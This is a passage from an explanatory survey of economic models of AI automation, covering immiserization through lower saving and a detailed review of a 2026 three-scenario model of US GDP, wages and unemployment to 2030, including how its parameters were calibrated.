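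Suppose the old technology produces 100 units and the firm pays 60 in wages, leaving 40. If the automation technology can produce 45 units with the same capital, the firm makes more profit by dismissing everyone, although output falls by more than half. Output exceeds its old level only when the new technology can produce more than 100 units. In Barkan's simulation, the firm replaces its whole workforce within a fairly narrow range of productivity, and output falls sharply before it recovers.

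The firm in this model gives up output because most of the proceeds would have gone to workers, not because it has trouble selling its products. Households own neither capital nor shares, so they lose their only source of income.

Barkan presents the model as a counterexample to the common assumption that higher productivity always raises output, and does not claim it describes a real economy. Real markets have more competition than the market in the model, and fast investment could shorten the period of lower output. Barkan leaves open what would happen if capital could grow.

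### When lower wages reduce saving

Automation can also cause the opposite problem, too little saving. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) uses an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation works when young and lives on its savings when old. If machines push down the wages of the young, the young save less. The next generation then starts with less capital, which can lower its wages further.

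In their example, machines suddenly become ten times as efficient, and the wage of young, unskilled workers falls from 5.10 to 2.53. People who are already old gain, because they own the machines and the skills that go with them. Every later generation is worse off, even though total output ends up higher than before.

Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, reduce the mechanism to its simplest form. Firms can produce with ordinary machines and workers, or with robots alone. When robots improve, savers move their money from ordinary machines to robots until both pay the same return. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wage falls. Future generations are worse off if

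ε/(1 − ε) > share of wages that people save

where ε is the share of income that goes to machines in ordinary production. The left side measures how much the wage falls, and the right side measures how much people benefit from higher returns on their savings.

If ε is one third, people lose in the long run when they save less than half their wages. The next table shows what happens when robots become twice as productive, which lowers the wage by 29 percent. The changes are expressed as an equivalent change in consumption throughout life:

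| Share of wages saved | People who have just finished working | Everyone born later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | up 23 percent | down 13 percent |
| 60 percent | up 52 percent | up 7 percent |

Caselli and Manning's theorem that new technology raises the average wage does not apply here. It assumes a constant interest rate, but in this model better robots raise the return on all capital.

Sachs and colleagues show that a government can make every generation better off by taxing retirees' capital income and giving the money to young workers. Their earlier paper, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), found that a large improvement can raise welfare in the long run even where a small one lowers it.

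Output can fall if saving drops far enough. Imas reports a simulation from *Robots Are Us*, a related paper by Benzell and co-authors, in which national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then settles 4.2 percent below its starting point. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

These models assume that people save only out of wages and only for their own old age. If people instead planned as though their families would last forever, higher returns would encourage them to save more and capital would recover. Each period in the models also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to react.

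Imas points out that the government should direct income to people who will spend it if demand is too weak, but to people who will save it if capital is too scarce. Imas favours giving everyone an ownership share in capital, which could help in both cases.

### Why long-run models leave demand out

Most models of growth over several decades assume that the economy uses all its workers and machines, and that all saving becomes investment. Korinek and Suh's model, Restrepo's model, and the scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues all make these assumptions. They are usually reasonable over long periods, because wages and prices have time to adjust and central banks have time to respond to a slump. Output then depends mainly on technology, labour and capital.

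The assumption is harder to defend for a fast transition. If the labour share fell sharply within five years, wages and interest rates might not adjust in time, and a deep slump could reduce investment for longer. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, weak demand also lowers potential output because it leaves the economy with less capital. A model that leaves out demand therefore gives a better estimate of what an economy could produce with AI than of what it would produce in any particular year.

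### Data centres as a source of demand

So far, AI has also added to demand. Companies that build data centres buy chips, power equipment and construction work long before their systems replace many workers. This corresponds to the first phase of Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, in which an investment boom raises the natural interest rate.

The effect of data-centre investment on growth can be misleading. If this investment rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth in demand. If it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1 percent, it subtracts about a point. Spending on imported chips goes to foreign producers, which reduces the effect at home.

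Subtracting data centres' contribution from GDP growth also doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without them. Matthew Yglesias criticises this calculation in the newsletter *Slow Boring*, arguing that a dynamic market economy does not work that way. Without the data-centre boom, some of the same builders and electricians would probably have worked on other projects, and lower interest rates might have encouraged other investment.

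Rising share prices also support spending, because shareholders who feel richer consume more. In a briefing on AI, Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, judges that this effect has so far supported demand more than AI investment has, but is even more fragile. Both depend on investors' expectations of future profits, so demand could weaken before AI has displaced many workers. If consumption fell permanently by 5 percent of GDP, as in the earlier example, other spending would have to be higher by the same amount every year to make up for it. Data centres could provide part of that spending, since their chips need regular replacement, but only while companies can sell enough of what they produce to pay for it.

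## One model in full: three scenarios for the United States to 2030

Most of the models so far isolate one or two mechanisms. The 2026 working paper by Korinek and colleagues combines task automation, a limited supply of capital and slow job search in one model of the US economy, which it simulates month by month to the start of 2030.

The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells AI systems. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote it, using the company's Claude model as a research and writing assistant. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Pascual Restrepo, Ben Moll and other economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Because of their comments, the model now allows AI to raise the return on capital and allows pay in the occupations that AI affects most to diverge from pay elsewhere.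 Both changes make the results worse for some workers.

### Two groups of occupations

The model has two groups of workers. One group works in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4 percent of American workers. AI can affect only this group's tasks. The other group is everyone else, including builders, electricians, cleaners and drivers. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, and the two groups start with equal wages. In reality, managers and professionals earn more than average, so the cognitive group's share of pay is above 62.4 percent.

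The division between the groups is rough. Nurses and schoolteachers count as cognitive workers because the official statistics class them as professionals, although much of their work is physical or personal. Anthropic's web page lists nursing as a less exposed occupation that displaced coders might enter, but in the model a coder who became a nurse would stay in the same group.

### Five inputs that describe AI

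Each scenario sets five numbers for 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Diffusion: share of the instances of those tasks done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Gain per task: rise in productivity where AI is in use | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
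| Automation share: share of AI use in which AI works alone | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks for people, per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that involves AI: 4, 12 or 30 percent. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI then affects 14 percent of tasks, and firms use it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. Both shares rise from there along S-shaped curves.

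The first two inputs affect the results only through their product. If AI could affect half of all tasks but firms used it on only 24 percent of the instances, the results for 2030 would be almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). His view is compatible with any of the three scenarios, depending on how slowly AI spreads.

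The automation share determines who receives the income. When AI works alone, the money that would have gone to wages goes to the owners of capital, but when AI assists, a worker still does the work, only faster. The cost of the work falls by the same percentage in both cases, so the automation share has no direct effect on measured productivity.

The elasticity of substitution of 0.5 applies between two instances of the same task as well as between different tasks, which is an unusual assumption about competition. It implies that if one law firm reviews contracts cheaply with AI and another does it by hand, few clients switch to the cheaper firm. In practice many would, and the model can represent this only by assuming faster diffusion.

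### From the inputs to output

By Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain in the substantial scenario is roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3.2 percent. The 0.6 is the labour share, because AI affects only work that people used to do. The next two numbers are the tasks affected and diffusion, and 0.45 is the gain per task in logarithms. The exact solution is 2.9 percent, and slightly faster research raises it to 3.1 percent.

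GDP rises by much more than that, 8.3 percent compared with the no-AI path (the same economy modelled without AI). Most of the difference comes from capital. Firms that automate need more computers and other equipment, so the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger. Capital receives about 42 percent of income on average over the period, so the larger stock adds about 5.6 percent to output. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a percent. Multiplying the three effects gives 8.3 percent.

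Firms have to pay more to attract the extra capital. In the substantial scenario, with a capital supply elasticity of 3, the rental rate rises by 4.6 percent, which raises the return after depreciation from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year. If workers could change jobs freely, wages would rise by 5.5 percent with a constant rental rate, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem, but by only 1.9 percent with the higher rate.

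### Losing a job and finding another

Workers cannot change jobs freely in the full model. Each month, it goes through these steps:

1. It calculates how many people each group would employ if moving were easy. By 2030 in the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations would need about 5 percent fewer workers and all other occupations about 8 percent more.
2. The cognitive wage falls towards the level at which firms would keep everyone, but half of the gap remains after a year.
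3. While the wage is above that level, cognitive employers want fewer workers. They leave jobs empty when people quit, and lay off more people if that is not enough.
4. The other occupations advertise some of the extra jobs they need to fill: 10 percent of the shortfall each month in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial one and 50 percent in the extreme one.
5. Unemployed people look for work in both groups, but searching outside their old group is much less effective. An hour of it counts for 17 percent of an hour in their own group in the modest scenario, 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one.

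In the substantial scenario, 2.5 percent of all workers have left cognitive jobs by 2030. That total consists of 1.8 percent who have found work in the other group and 0.7 percent who are still looking.

In the model, everyone who changes groups has to pass through unemployment, and nobody leaves the labour force. In reality, some workers would move straight from one job to another, which would make unemployment lower than in the model. Others would stop looking for work, as in Levy Yeyati's model of retraining queues, which would also lower the unemployment rate even though they hadn't found jobs.

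### The results for 2030

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent. The results with AI are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | up 1.6 percent | up 8.3 percent | up 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
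| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | up 0.7 percent | up 2.1 percent | up 9.7 percent |
| – cognitive occupations | up 0.4 percent | down 0.3 percent | down 11.5 percent |
| – all other occupations | up 1.1 percent | up 5.9 percent | up 33.6 percent |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | down 0.5 percent | down 3.9 percent | down 21.5 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
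| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years, which would be hard to notice. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, at the peak of the dot-com boom. The labour share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment barely changes, because the other occupations hire most of the people who lose cognitive jobs.

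The extreme scenario has no precedent, with overall unemployment higher than at its peak after the 2008 financial crisis even though the economy is booming. About 13 percent of all workers have left cognitive jobs, and fewer than half of those who left have found other work.

Pay in the cognitive occupations is about 6 percent lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, a smaller fall than the table may suggest. Anthropic's web page describes a fall of more than 10 percent by 2030, but that is relative to the no-AI path, on which wages grow by 1.67 percent a year.

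### Why total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all tasks and works alone on 90 percent of those, so machines take over 27 percent of the work that people did. If nothing else changed, the labour share would fall by 27 percent, from 60 to about 44 percent of income. Because the machines are much cheaper than the workers they replace, a smaller part of spending goes to the automated tasks, which raises the labour share to 49 percent. The higher rental rate then lowers it to 45 percent.

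GDP rises by about a third, which by the wage identity offsets the lower labour share, so total labour income stays about the same. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

Total pay in the cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, because fewer people work in them and those who remain earn less, while total pay in all other occupations rises by about half. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer worth about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, would fully compensate the cognitive workers. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI.

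The paper does not predict such a transfer. It notes that no transfer on this scale has followed earlier technological change, and that regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated. Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* makes the same point sarcastically in response to Anthropic's remark that the challenge is to share the gains broadly.

### How much depends on the supply of capital

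The small effect on total labour income is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Korinek and colleagues ran the model again with other capital supply elasticities:

| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | up 6.4 percent | up 8.3 percent | up 9.1 percent | up 10.0 percent |
| Average wage | down 1.6 percent | up 2.1 percent | up 3.7 percent | up 5.6 percent |
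| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | up 21.3 percent | up 32.4 percent | up 37.2 percent | up 43.3 percent |
| Average wage | down 9.2 percent | up 9.7 percent | up 18.3 percent | up 30.1 percent |
| Labour share | 41.2 percent | 45.2 percent | 46.9 percent | 49.1 percent |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income (GDP multiplied by the labour share) is about 17 percent lower than without AI when the elasticity is 1, and about 17 percent higher when capital is available at an unchanged price. The website The State of AI points out that Anthropic's public tool shows average wages rising in all three scenarios, although the paper's own tests include cases where wages fall.

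An elasticity of 3 looks high for the extreme scenario. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 times annual GDP, so a 56 percent increase is worth almost two years of GDP. To build it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, firms would have to invest more than half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter or so that already goes to replacing worn-out capital and keeping up with ordinary growth. Even with an elasticity of 1, total investment would have to more than double.

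Foreign investors could supply some of the capital, and Korinek and colleagues chose a high value partly because the world market finances AI computing. But other countries would probably want more capital for AI at the same time. The model does not track how output is divided between consumption and investment, so it cannot show whether enough capital would be available. It also does not account for people's tendency to save less when they expect to be much richer soon. Korinek and colleagues plan to add this and say it could raise the return to capital substantially, which would be bad for wages, judging by the table.

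AI can also hurt workers when the economic gains are smaller than in the extreme scenario. In one test, AI is as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but capital supply has an elasticity of 1, AI works alone 90 percent of the time, no new tasks appear, and changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating the cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gains, compared with just over a third in the extreme scenario.

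### How much depends on how fast wages fall

The speed at which cognitive wages adjust is just as uncertain. It mainly determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario, the results are:

| Share of the wage gap left after a year | None | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage | down 42.2 percent | down 11.5 percent | down 2.9 percent | up 2.8 percent |
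| Wage in all other occupations | up 70.1 percent | up 33.6 percent | up 25.8 percent | up 21.1 percent |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | down 1.3 percent | down 21.5 percent | down 25.9 percent | down 28.5 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6 percent | 17.9 percent | 21.7 percent | 24.0 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1 percent | 11.9 percent | 13.9 percent | 15.2 percent |

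With fully flexible wages, AI causes no extra unemployment, but pay for cognitive work collapses. With very rigid wages, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work, while those who keep their cognitive jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI. Someone who looked only at pay or only at unemployment could therefore badly misjudge the damage.

The flexible-wage column probably exaggerates the difference in pay. People in the other occupations end up earning almost three times as much as cognitive workers, yet hardly anyone changes groups, because in the model the decision to quit depends on how easy it is to find a job, not on how much the job pays. In a real economy, many office workers would leave for the better-paid jobs, which would narrow the difference and reduce employment in the cognitive occupations.

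### What American adults expect

In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI. One question was when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for the model:

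| Input | Median answer | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 44 percent | between substantial and extreme |
| Diffusion | 40 percent | substantial |
| Gain per task | about 55 percent | substantial |
| Automation share | 47 percent | modest |
| Time for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | about 8 months | between substantial and extreme |

About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent said it cuts the time by half or more. 52 percent expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees, but 32 percent think it never will.

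Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment is 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results range from 3 to 19 percent above that path. According to Anthropic's web page, about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

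Respondents were not asked about GDP or unemployment, so these results are not the public's forecasts of either. The results also depend on the model's other inputs, such as the supply of capital, and Korinek and colleagues kept those inputs at the substantial scenario's values.

Some of the answers are hard to interpret. The question about time savings concerned today's AI, but the model applies the answer to 2030. Respondents also expected AI to be able to do more of the eight listed tasks than of their own work. Among people in cognitive occupations, the median estimate for their own working hours by 2030 was 27 percent, but their answers about the tasks implied 71 percent. If the lower figure is right, AI would affect only about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

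### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list many omissions. The most important for the results are:

- **Robots.** AI does no physical work in the model, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Better robots could reduce the large wage gains in the other occupations and leave displaced cognitive workers with fewer places to go.
- **Weak demand.** Nolan criticises the model for assuming that firms can sell everything they produce, even after mass job losses.
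- **Business cycles.** There are no recessions or financial crises, so investment in AI cannot collapse. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, so the omission does not clearly make the results too optimistic.
- **Individual workers.** An accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage. In the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and people who change occupation lose the most.
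- **Feedback from research to automation.** Faster research makes people more productive but never helps AI take over more tasks. Self-improving AI can enter the model only if the user assumes a larger gain per task or more capable AI from the start.
- **Politics.** Governments do not respond to any of these changes. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds that voters might oppose data centres or demand a pause in AI development, which would slow everything down.

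The model also leaves out catastrophes caused by AI, which could matter more than all of these.

### What the reviewers still dispute

Anthropic lists several reviewer criticisms that the current version does not resolve. Some reviewers doubt that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. The model largely assumes that they will, and the scenario affects only how much. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so demand for a cheaper task never grows enough to keep all its workers busy, and cognitive employment falls even if AI only ever assists people. With an elasticity above 1 and AI that mostly assists, cognitive employment could rise instead.

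More than one reviewer thinks the model may understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Yet Anthropic says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so the model takes the main result of that process as given.

Reviewers also disagree about the range of scenarios. Some see the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others think the modest one understates effects that are already visible.

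Moll, one of the reviewers, has since published an essay with Alex Imas that rejects forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. According to Nolan, Moll argues that explosive growth would require five things:

1. Automation spreads much faster than it ever has.
2. People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
3. There is enough demand for all the new output.
4. No major cyber incidents undermine trust and investment.
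5. AI starts to improve itself through automated research.

The extreme scenario assumes the first and third conditions and leaves out the risk in the fourth. It does not meet the second, because the share of spending on automated tasks falls as they become cheaper. Growth still reaches 15 percent, but only in the year when AI is spreading fastest, and one such year is easier to produce than a decade of them.

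### How far the extreme scenario is from full automation

Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people still take part in a tenth of that work. The model therefore describes an economy that is approaching the point where machines do most of the work but has not reached it. Anthropic's description of AI that outperforms people at "the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks" refers to what AI can do. It can do about 80 percent of cognitive work, but firms use it for about half.

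The paper's equations can show what would happen if AI did all cognitive work. The next table keeps the extreme scenario's other inputs and the capital supply elasticity of 3, lets workers change occupation freely, and ignores the small effect of faster research:

| | AI does 30 percent of tasks | AI does all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | up 43 percent | up 135 percent |
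| Average wage | up 6.5 percent | down 4 percent |
| Labour share | 45 percent | 25 percent |

The first column differs from the published results because nobody is stuck in unemployment. In the second, the average wage is lower than without AI, although people still do all the physical work. The capital stock has to triple, and the higher price of capital more than offsets the gain in productivity. If the price of capital did not change, the average wage would more than double.

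Without further increases in the gain per task, GDP would reach the ceiling shown in the second column after about four more years at the 2030 growth rate. Faster growth after that would require better AI or machines that could also do physical work.

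## Choosing parameter values when no past episode is comparable

Korinek and colleagues had to put more than 30 numbers into their equations before the model could produce any result for 2030. In this step, called calibration, economists can measure a number in today's economy, borrow it from studies of earlier periods, or assume it. A borrowed number is less reliable the less the earlier period resembles the one in the model, and no earlier period resembles an economy in which machines do most of the work.

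### Measured, borrowed and assumed numbers

The table sorts the most important numbers in the scenario model. Where three values appear, they belong to the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

| Number | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations' share of employment | 62.4 percent | Measured |
| Tasks AI affects, mid-2026 | 14 percent | Measured, from records of how people use Claude at work |
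| Diffusion, mid-2026 | 10 percent | Measured in surveys of firms, then adjusted by judgement |
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) | 0.5 | Borrowed |
| Capital supply elasticity | 3 | Borrowed, then halved by judgement |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | Borrowed for the modest scenario, otherwise assumed |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group | 17, 8, 4 percent | Borrowed for the modest scenario, otherwise assumed |
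| Share of AI use in which AI works alone | 50, 75, 90 percent | Close to current use in the modest scenario, otherwise assumed |
| Share of the cognitive wage gap left after a year | 50 percent | Assumed, between two conflicting sets of evidence |
| Share of missing workers that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10, 25, 50 percent | Assumed |
| Tasks affected, diffusion and gain per task in 2030 | see the previous section | Assumed |

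The last row matters most for GDP, and no data can supply it because it describes the future.

Some of the measured values also depend heavily on judgement. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Firms that use AI do so for only some tasks and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues chose a value of 10 percent. Adjusting downward is sensible, but the 10 percent was not calculated from either figure.

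The current productivity gain per task is even less certain. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies that AI makes people almost five times as productive at the tasks they use it for. The scenarios start from gains of 35 to 57 percent, which are closer to the results of workplace trials.

### Estimates of substitution between tasks

Modellers have applied the value of 0.5 for σ to narrower categories than those it was estimated for. Humlum (2019) estimated it for substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) used it for tasks, and Korinek and colleagues apply it even to two instances of the same task. Narrower categories are usually easier to substitute for one another, so the right value for tasks could be higher. Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), who also studied occupations, found an elasticity above 1.

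Many more studies estimate substitution between capital and labour, which is related to σ but differs from it. When wages rise, firms use more of the tasks that machines already do, by an amount that depends on σ, and they may also automate more tasks. Estimates of capital–labour substitution can include both responses, so they are better read as an upper limit on σ. Jones and Tonetti used such evidence to bound σ and then chose 0.3.

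The evidence on how easily capital substitutes for labour is itself disputed. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for three problems. The largest was publication bias, where some results are published more easily than others. The other two were relying on comparisons between countries and ignoring information about how firms choose their capital.

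*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a different meta-analysis, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*. Erdil and colleagues take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from it and choose a value equivalent to a σ of about 0.61. They apply this value to substitution between labour tasks, and their model does not allow values of 1 or more.

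These differences are enormous near full automation. The next table uses the output ceiling from the section on bottlenecks and shows how much output could rise if half of all tasks became free:

| σ | Where the value comes from | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues, after corrections | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | Humlum | 4-fold |
| 0.61 | GATE's default | 5.8-fold |
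| 0.87 | Top of the range behind GATE's default | 207-fold |
| 0.9 | Gechert and colleagues, before corrections | 1,024-fold |
| above 1 | Burstein and co-authors | no limit |

A poor estimate of σ can invalidate a model of full automation but is tolerable in a model of the years to 2030. If workers can change jobs freely, the substantial scenario's equations give a GDP gain of 8.7 percent with σ at 0.3, 8.9 percent at 0.5 and 10.4 percent at 1.5.

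### How many new tasks appear

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but that only about one new task appeared for every two automated between 1987 and 2017. They inferred both estimates from changes in industries' labour shares, not from a count of tasks, after allowing for changes in prices and in the size of each industry.

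Korinek and colleagues use the more recent ratio in the modest scenario and lower ratios in the other two. None of their scenarios uses the ratio from 1947–87. The two ratios differ by a factor of two even though they come from consecutive periods in the same country, so there is no single historical rate to use.

Applying a past ratio of new tasks to automated ones may also be a mistake, because new tasks might appear at a steady pace each year, however fast firms automate old ones. According to *GATE*, the 2019 study found that workers had a net loss of about 10 percent of tasks between 1987 and 2017. If new tasks replaced half of the automated ones, firms automated about 20 percent and created about 10 percent in those 30 years. At that pace, the six years to 2030 would bring new tasks worth about 2 percent of all work.

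| Scenario | Work AI takes over by 2030 | New tasks per automated task, at the historical pace | Ratio in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2 percent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Substantial | 9 percent | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Extreme | 27 percent | 0.07 | 0 |

The lower ratios in the faster scenarios are therefore easier to defend than they look. They may even be too high, because some new tasks would only offset older kinds of automation. But firms might create tasks faster if many capable people were looking for work, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts.

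### Moving to another occupation

The effectiveness of job search outside one's own group has the clearest derivation. In survey data for 2010–19, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one in the other group. Among unemployed people from all other occupations, 11 percent of those who found a job took a cognitive one. Korinek and colleagues turn these shares into a search discount, μ, in three steps:

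1. They convert the shares into odds. The odds of leaving cognitive work are 19/81, or 0.23, and the odds of entering it are 11/89, or 0.12.
2. In the model, the odds of leaving equal μ times the hiring rate in other occupations divided by the hiring rate in cognitive ones. The odds of entering equal μ times the inverse of that ratio.
3. Multiplying the two odds cancels the hiring rates and leaves μ². So μ is the square root of 0.23 × 0.12, or 0.17.

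Korinek and colleagues keep this value, which describes ordinary years, in the modest scenario. They give two reasons for using a lower value in the other scenarios. First, unemployed sales and office workers left cognitive work 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals did so only 10 percent of the time, which would imply a μ of about 0.09. Second, changing occupation is presumably harder when many people try at once.

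The 0.08 used in the substantial scenario is close to an observed value, but the 0.04 used in the extreme scenario is a guess. The lower value may partly double-count the difficulty of finding work, since the model already makes jobs harder to find when many people compete for few vacancies. It also doesn't account for pay. In the extreme scenario, workers in other occupations end up earning about 50 percent more than cognitive workers, which gives cognitive workers a much stronger reason to switch than most people had in 2010–19.

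No comparable evidence exists for how quickly the growing occupations would advertise jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that these occupations advertise jobs faster in the more extreme scenarios, which partly offsets the greater difficulty of switching occupations.

### How fast pay falls

Evidence on wages supports opposite conclusions depending on which workers economists study. Employers usually reset the base pay of existing staff about once a year and rarely cut it in money terms. Without a cut, real pay falls only through inflation, and at 2 percent inflation a frozen salary takes about 11 years to lose a fifth of its value. Based on evidence from these workers, Korinek and colleagues would expect about 90 percent of any gap between the actual wage and the market-clearing wage to remain after a year.

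Pay is much more flexible for people who change jobs. New employees' wages move almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers usually earn less in their next job.

Both findings can be true, but the model has only one cognitive wage. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap remains after a year, reasoning that employers and workers adjust faster when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that real wages fell by several percent within two years during the 2021–23 inflation.

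The first example is stronger. Real wages fell in 2021–23 because prices rose unusually fast, and a central bank that kept inflation at 2 percent would prevent that. If pay were as sticky as it is for existing staff, more of the damage would come as unemployment.

### Farm work, Chinese imports and mass layoffs

People often compare AI with a whole past episode instead of borrowing single numbers. The usefulness of such a comparison depends on how fast the change came, how many workers it affected and whether they could move to other work.

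| Episode | Speed | Breadth | Where workers could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline of American farm work, 1900–2000 | About 0.4 percent of all workers a year | About 40 percent of workers at the start | Growing factories, shops and offices |
| Chinese import competition | About a decade | Manufacturing, mostly in certain regions | Service jobs, many of them in other regions |
| Mass layoffs | Immediate | One firm or plant | Often the same occupation at another firm |
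| Substantial scenario | About 0.7 percent of all workers a year | Cognitive occupations, 62 percent of workers | Physical and personal work |
| Extreme scenario | Almost 4 percent of all workers a year | Cognitive occupations, 62 percent of workers | Physical and personal work, until robots improve |

Of the three historical cases, only the decline of farm work was comparably broad, and it did not leave people permanently without work. But it took a century, so many farmers never had to change occupation because their children chose a different one. Korinek and colleagues note that a large part of past movement between occupations likewise came from people entering and leaving the labour force. The extreme scenario is about ten times as fast, so most people who change occupation would have to do so mid-career.

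The shock from Chinese import competition was faster but far smaller. Economists commonly put the loss at around two million American jobs, less than 2 percent of employment. The regions that lost factories still suffered for years, even though the rest of the economy was creating jobs. *GATE* cites studies of such shocks, which typically find that workers have great difficulty moving between sectors, occupations and regions. This is good evidence that job creation elsewhere is not enough to help displaced workers recover. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a shock to office work, which is spread more evenly across the country.

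Mass layoffs provide the best data on individuals, including the pay losses of 10 to 20 percent in the previous section. After an ordinary layoff, many workers can limit their loss by doing the same job at another firm, but AI could reduce demand for that occupation everywhere. Average losses would then probably be larger, unless pay in the growing occupations rose enough to compensate.

### Why past estimates may not carry over

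Better data on the past would not solve the whole problem, because estimated elasticities describe how people and firms respond to the mostly small changes that economists have observed. The small task economy showed that an elasticity between labour and capital measured under partial automation can be far too low near full automation.

People also change their behaviour when the rules change, which is why the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 against using past statistical relationships to predict the effects of new policies. Households that expect AI to make them much richer in ten years may save less today. Workers who expect AI to eliminate their occupation may retrain early, accept lower pay or demand protection from their government. Past data on saving, wages or job changes contain none of these responses, because nobody had reason to expect such a change.

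Different equations can also fit the past equally well and then diverge. An optional part of *GATE* uses a set of curves for the share of tasks AI can do as computing power grows. The curves are identical at first, but then one continues to 100 percent while the others level off below it. No data from before the split could show which curve is right. The choice matters because, with plentiful capital, wages can be very high when machines can do almost every task and collapse once they can do them all.

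Even the share of tasks that machines have taken over depends on the starting date. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800. People found other things to do, so a modeller cannot simply carry an automation rate from one period into the next as if the list of human tasks were fixed.

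### Reporting ranges

Modellers most often respond by showing results for several values. The three scenarios and the tables for different capital supply elasticities and rates of wage adjustment are examples. GATE gives a range for most of its parameters and lets users change them.

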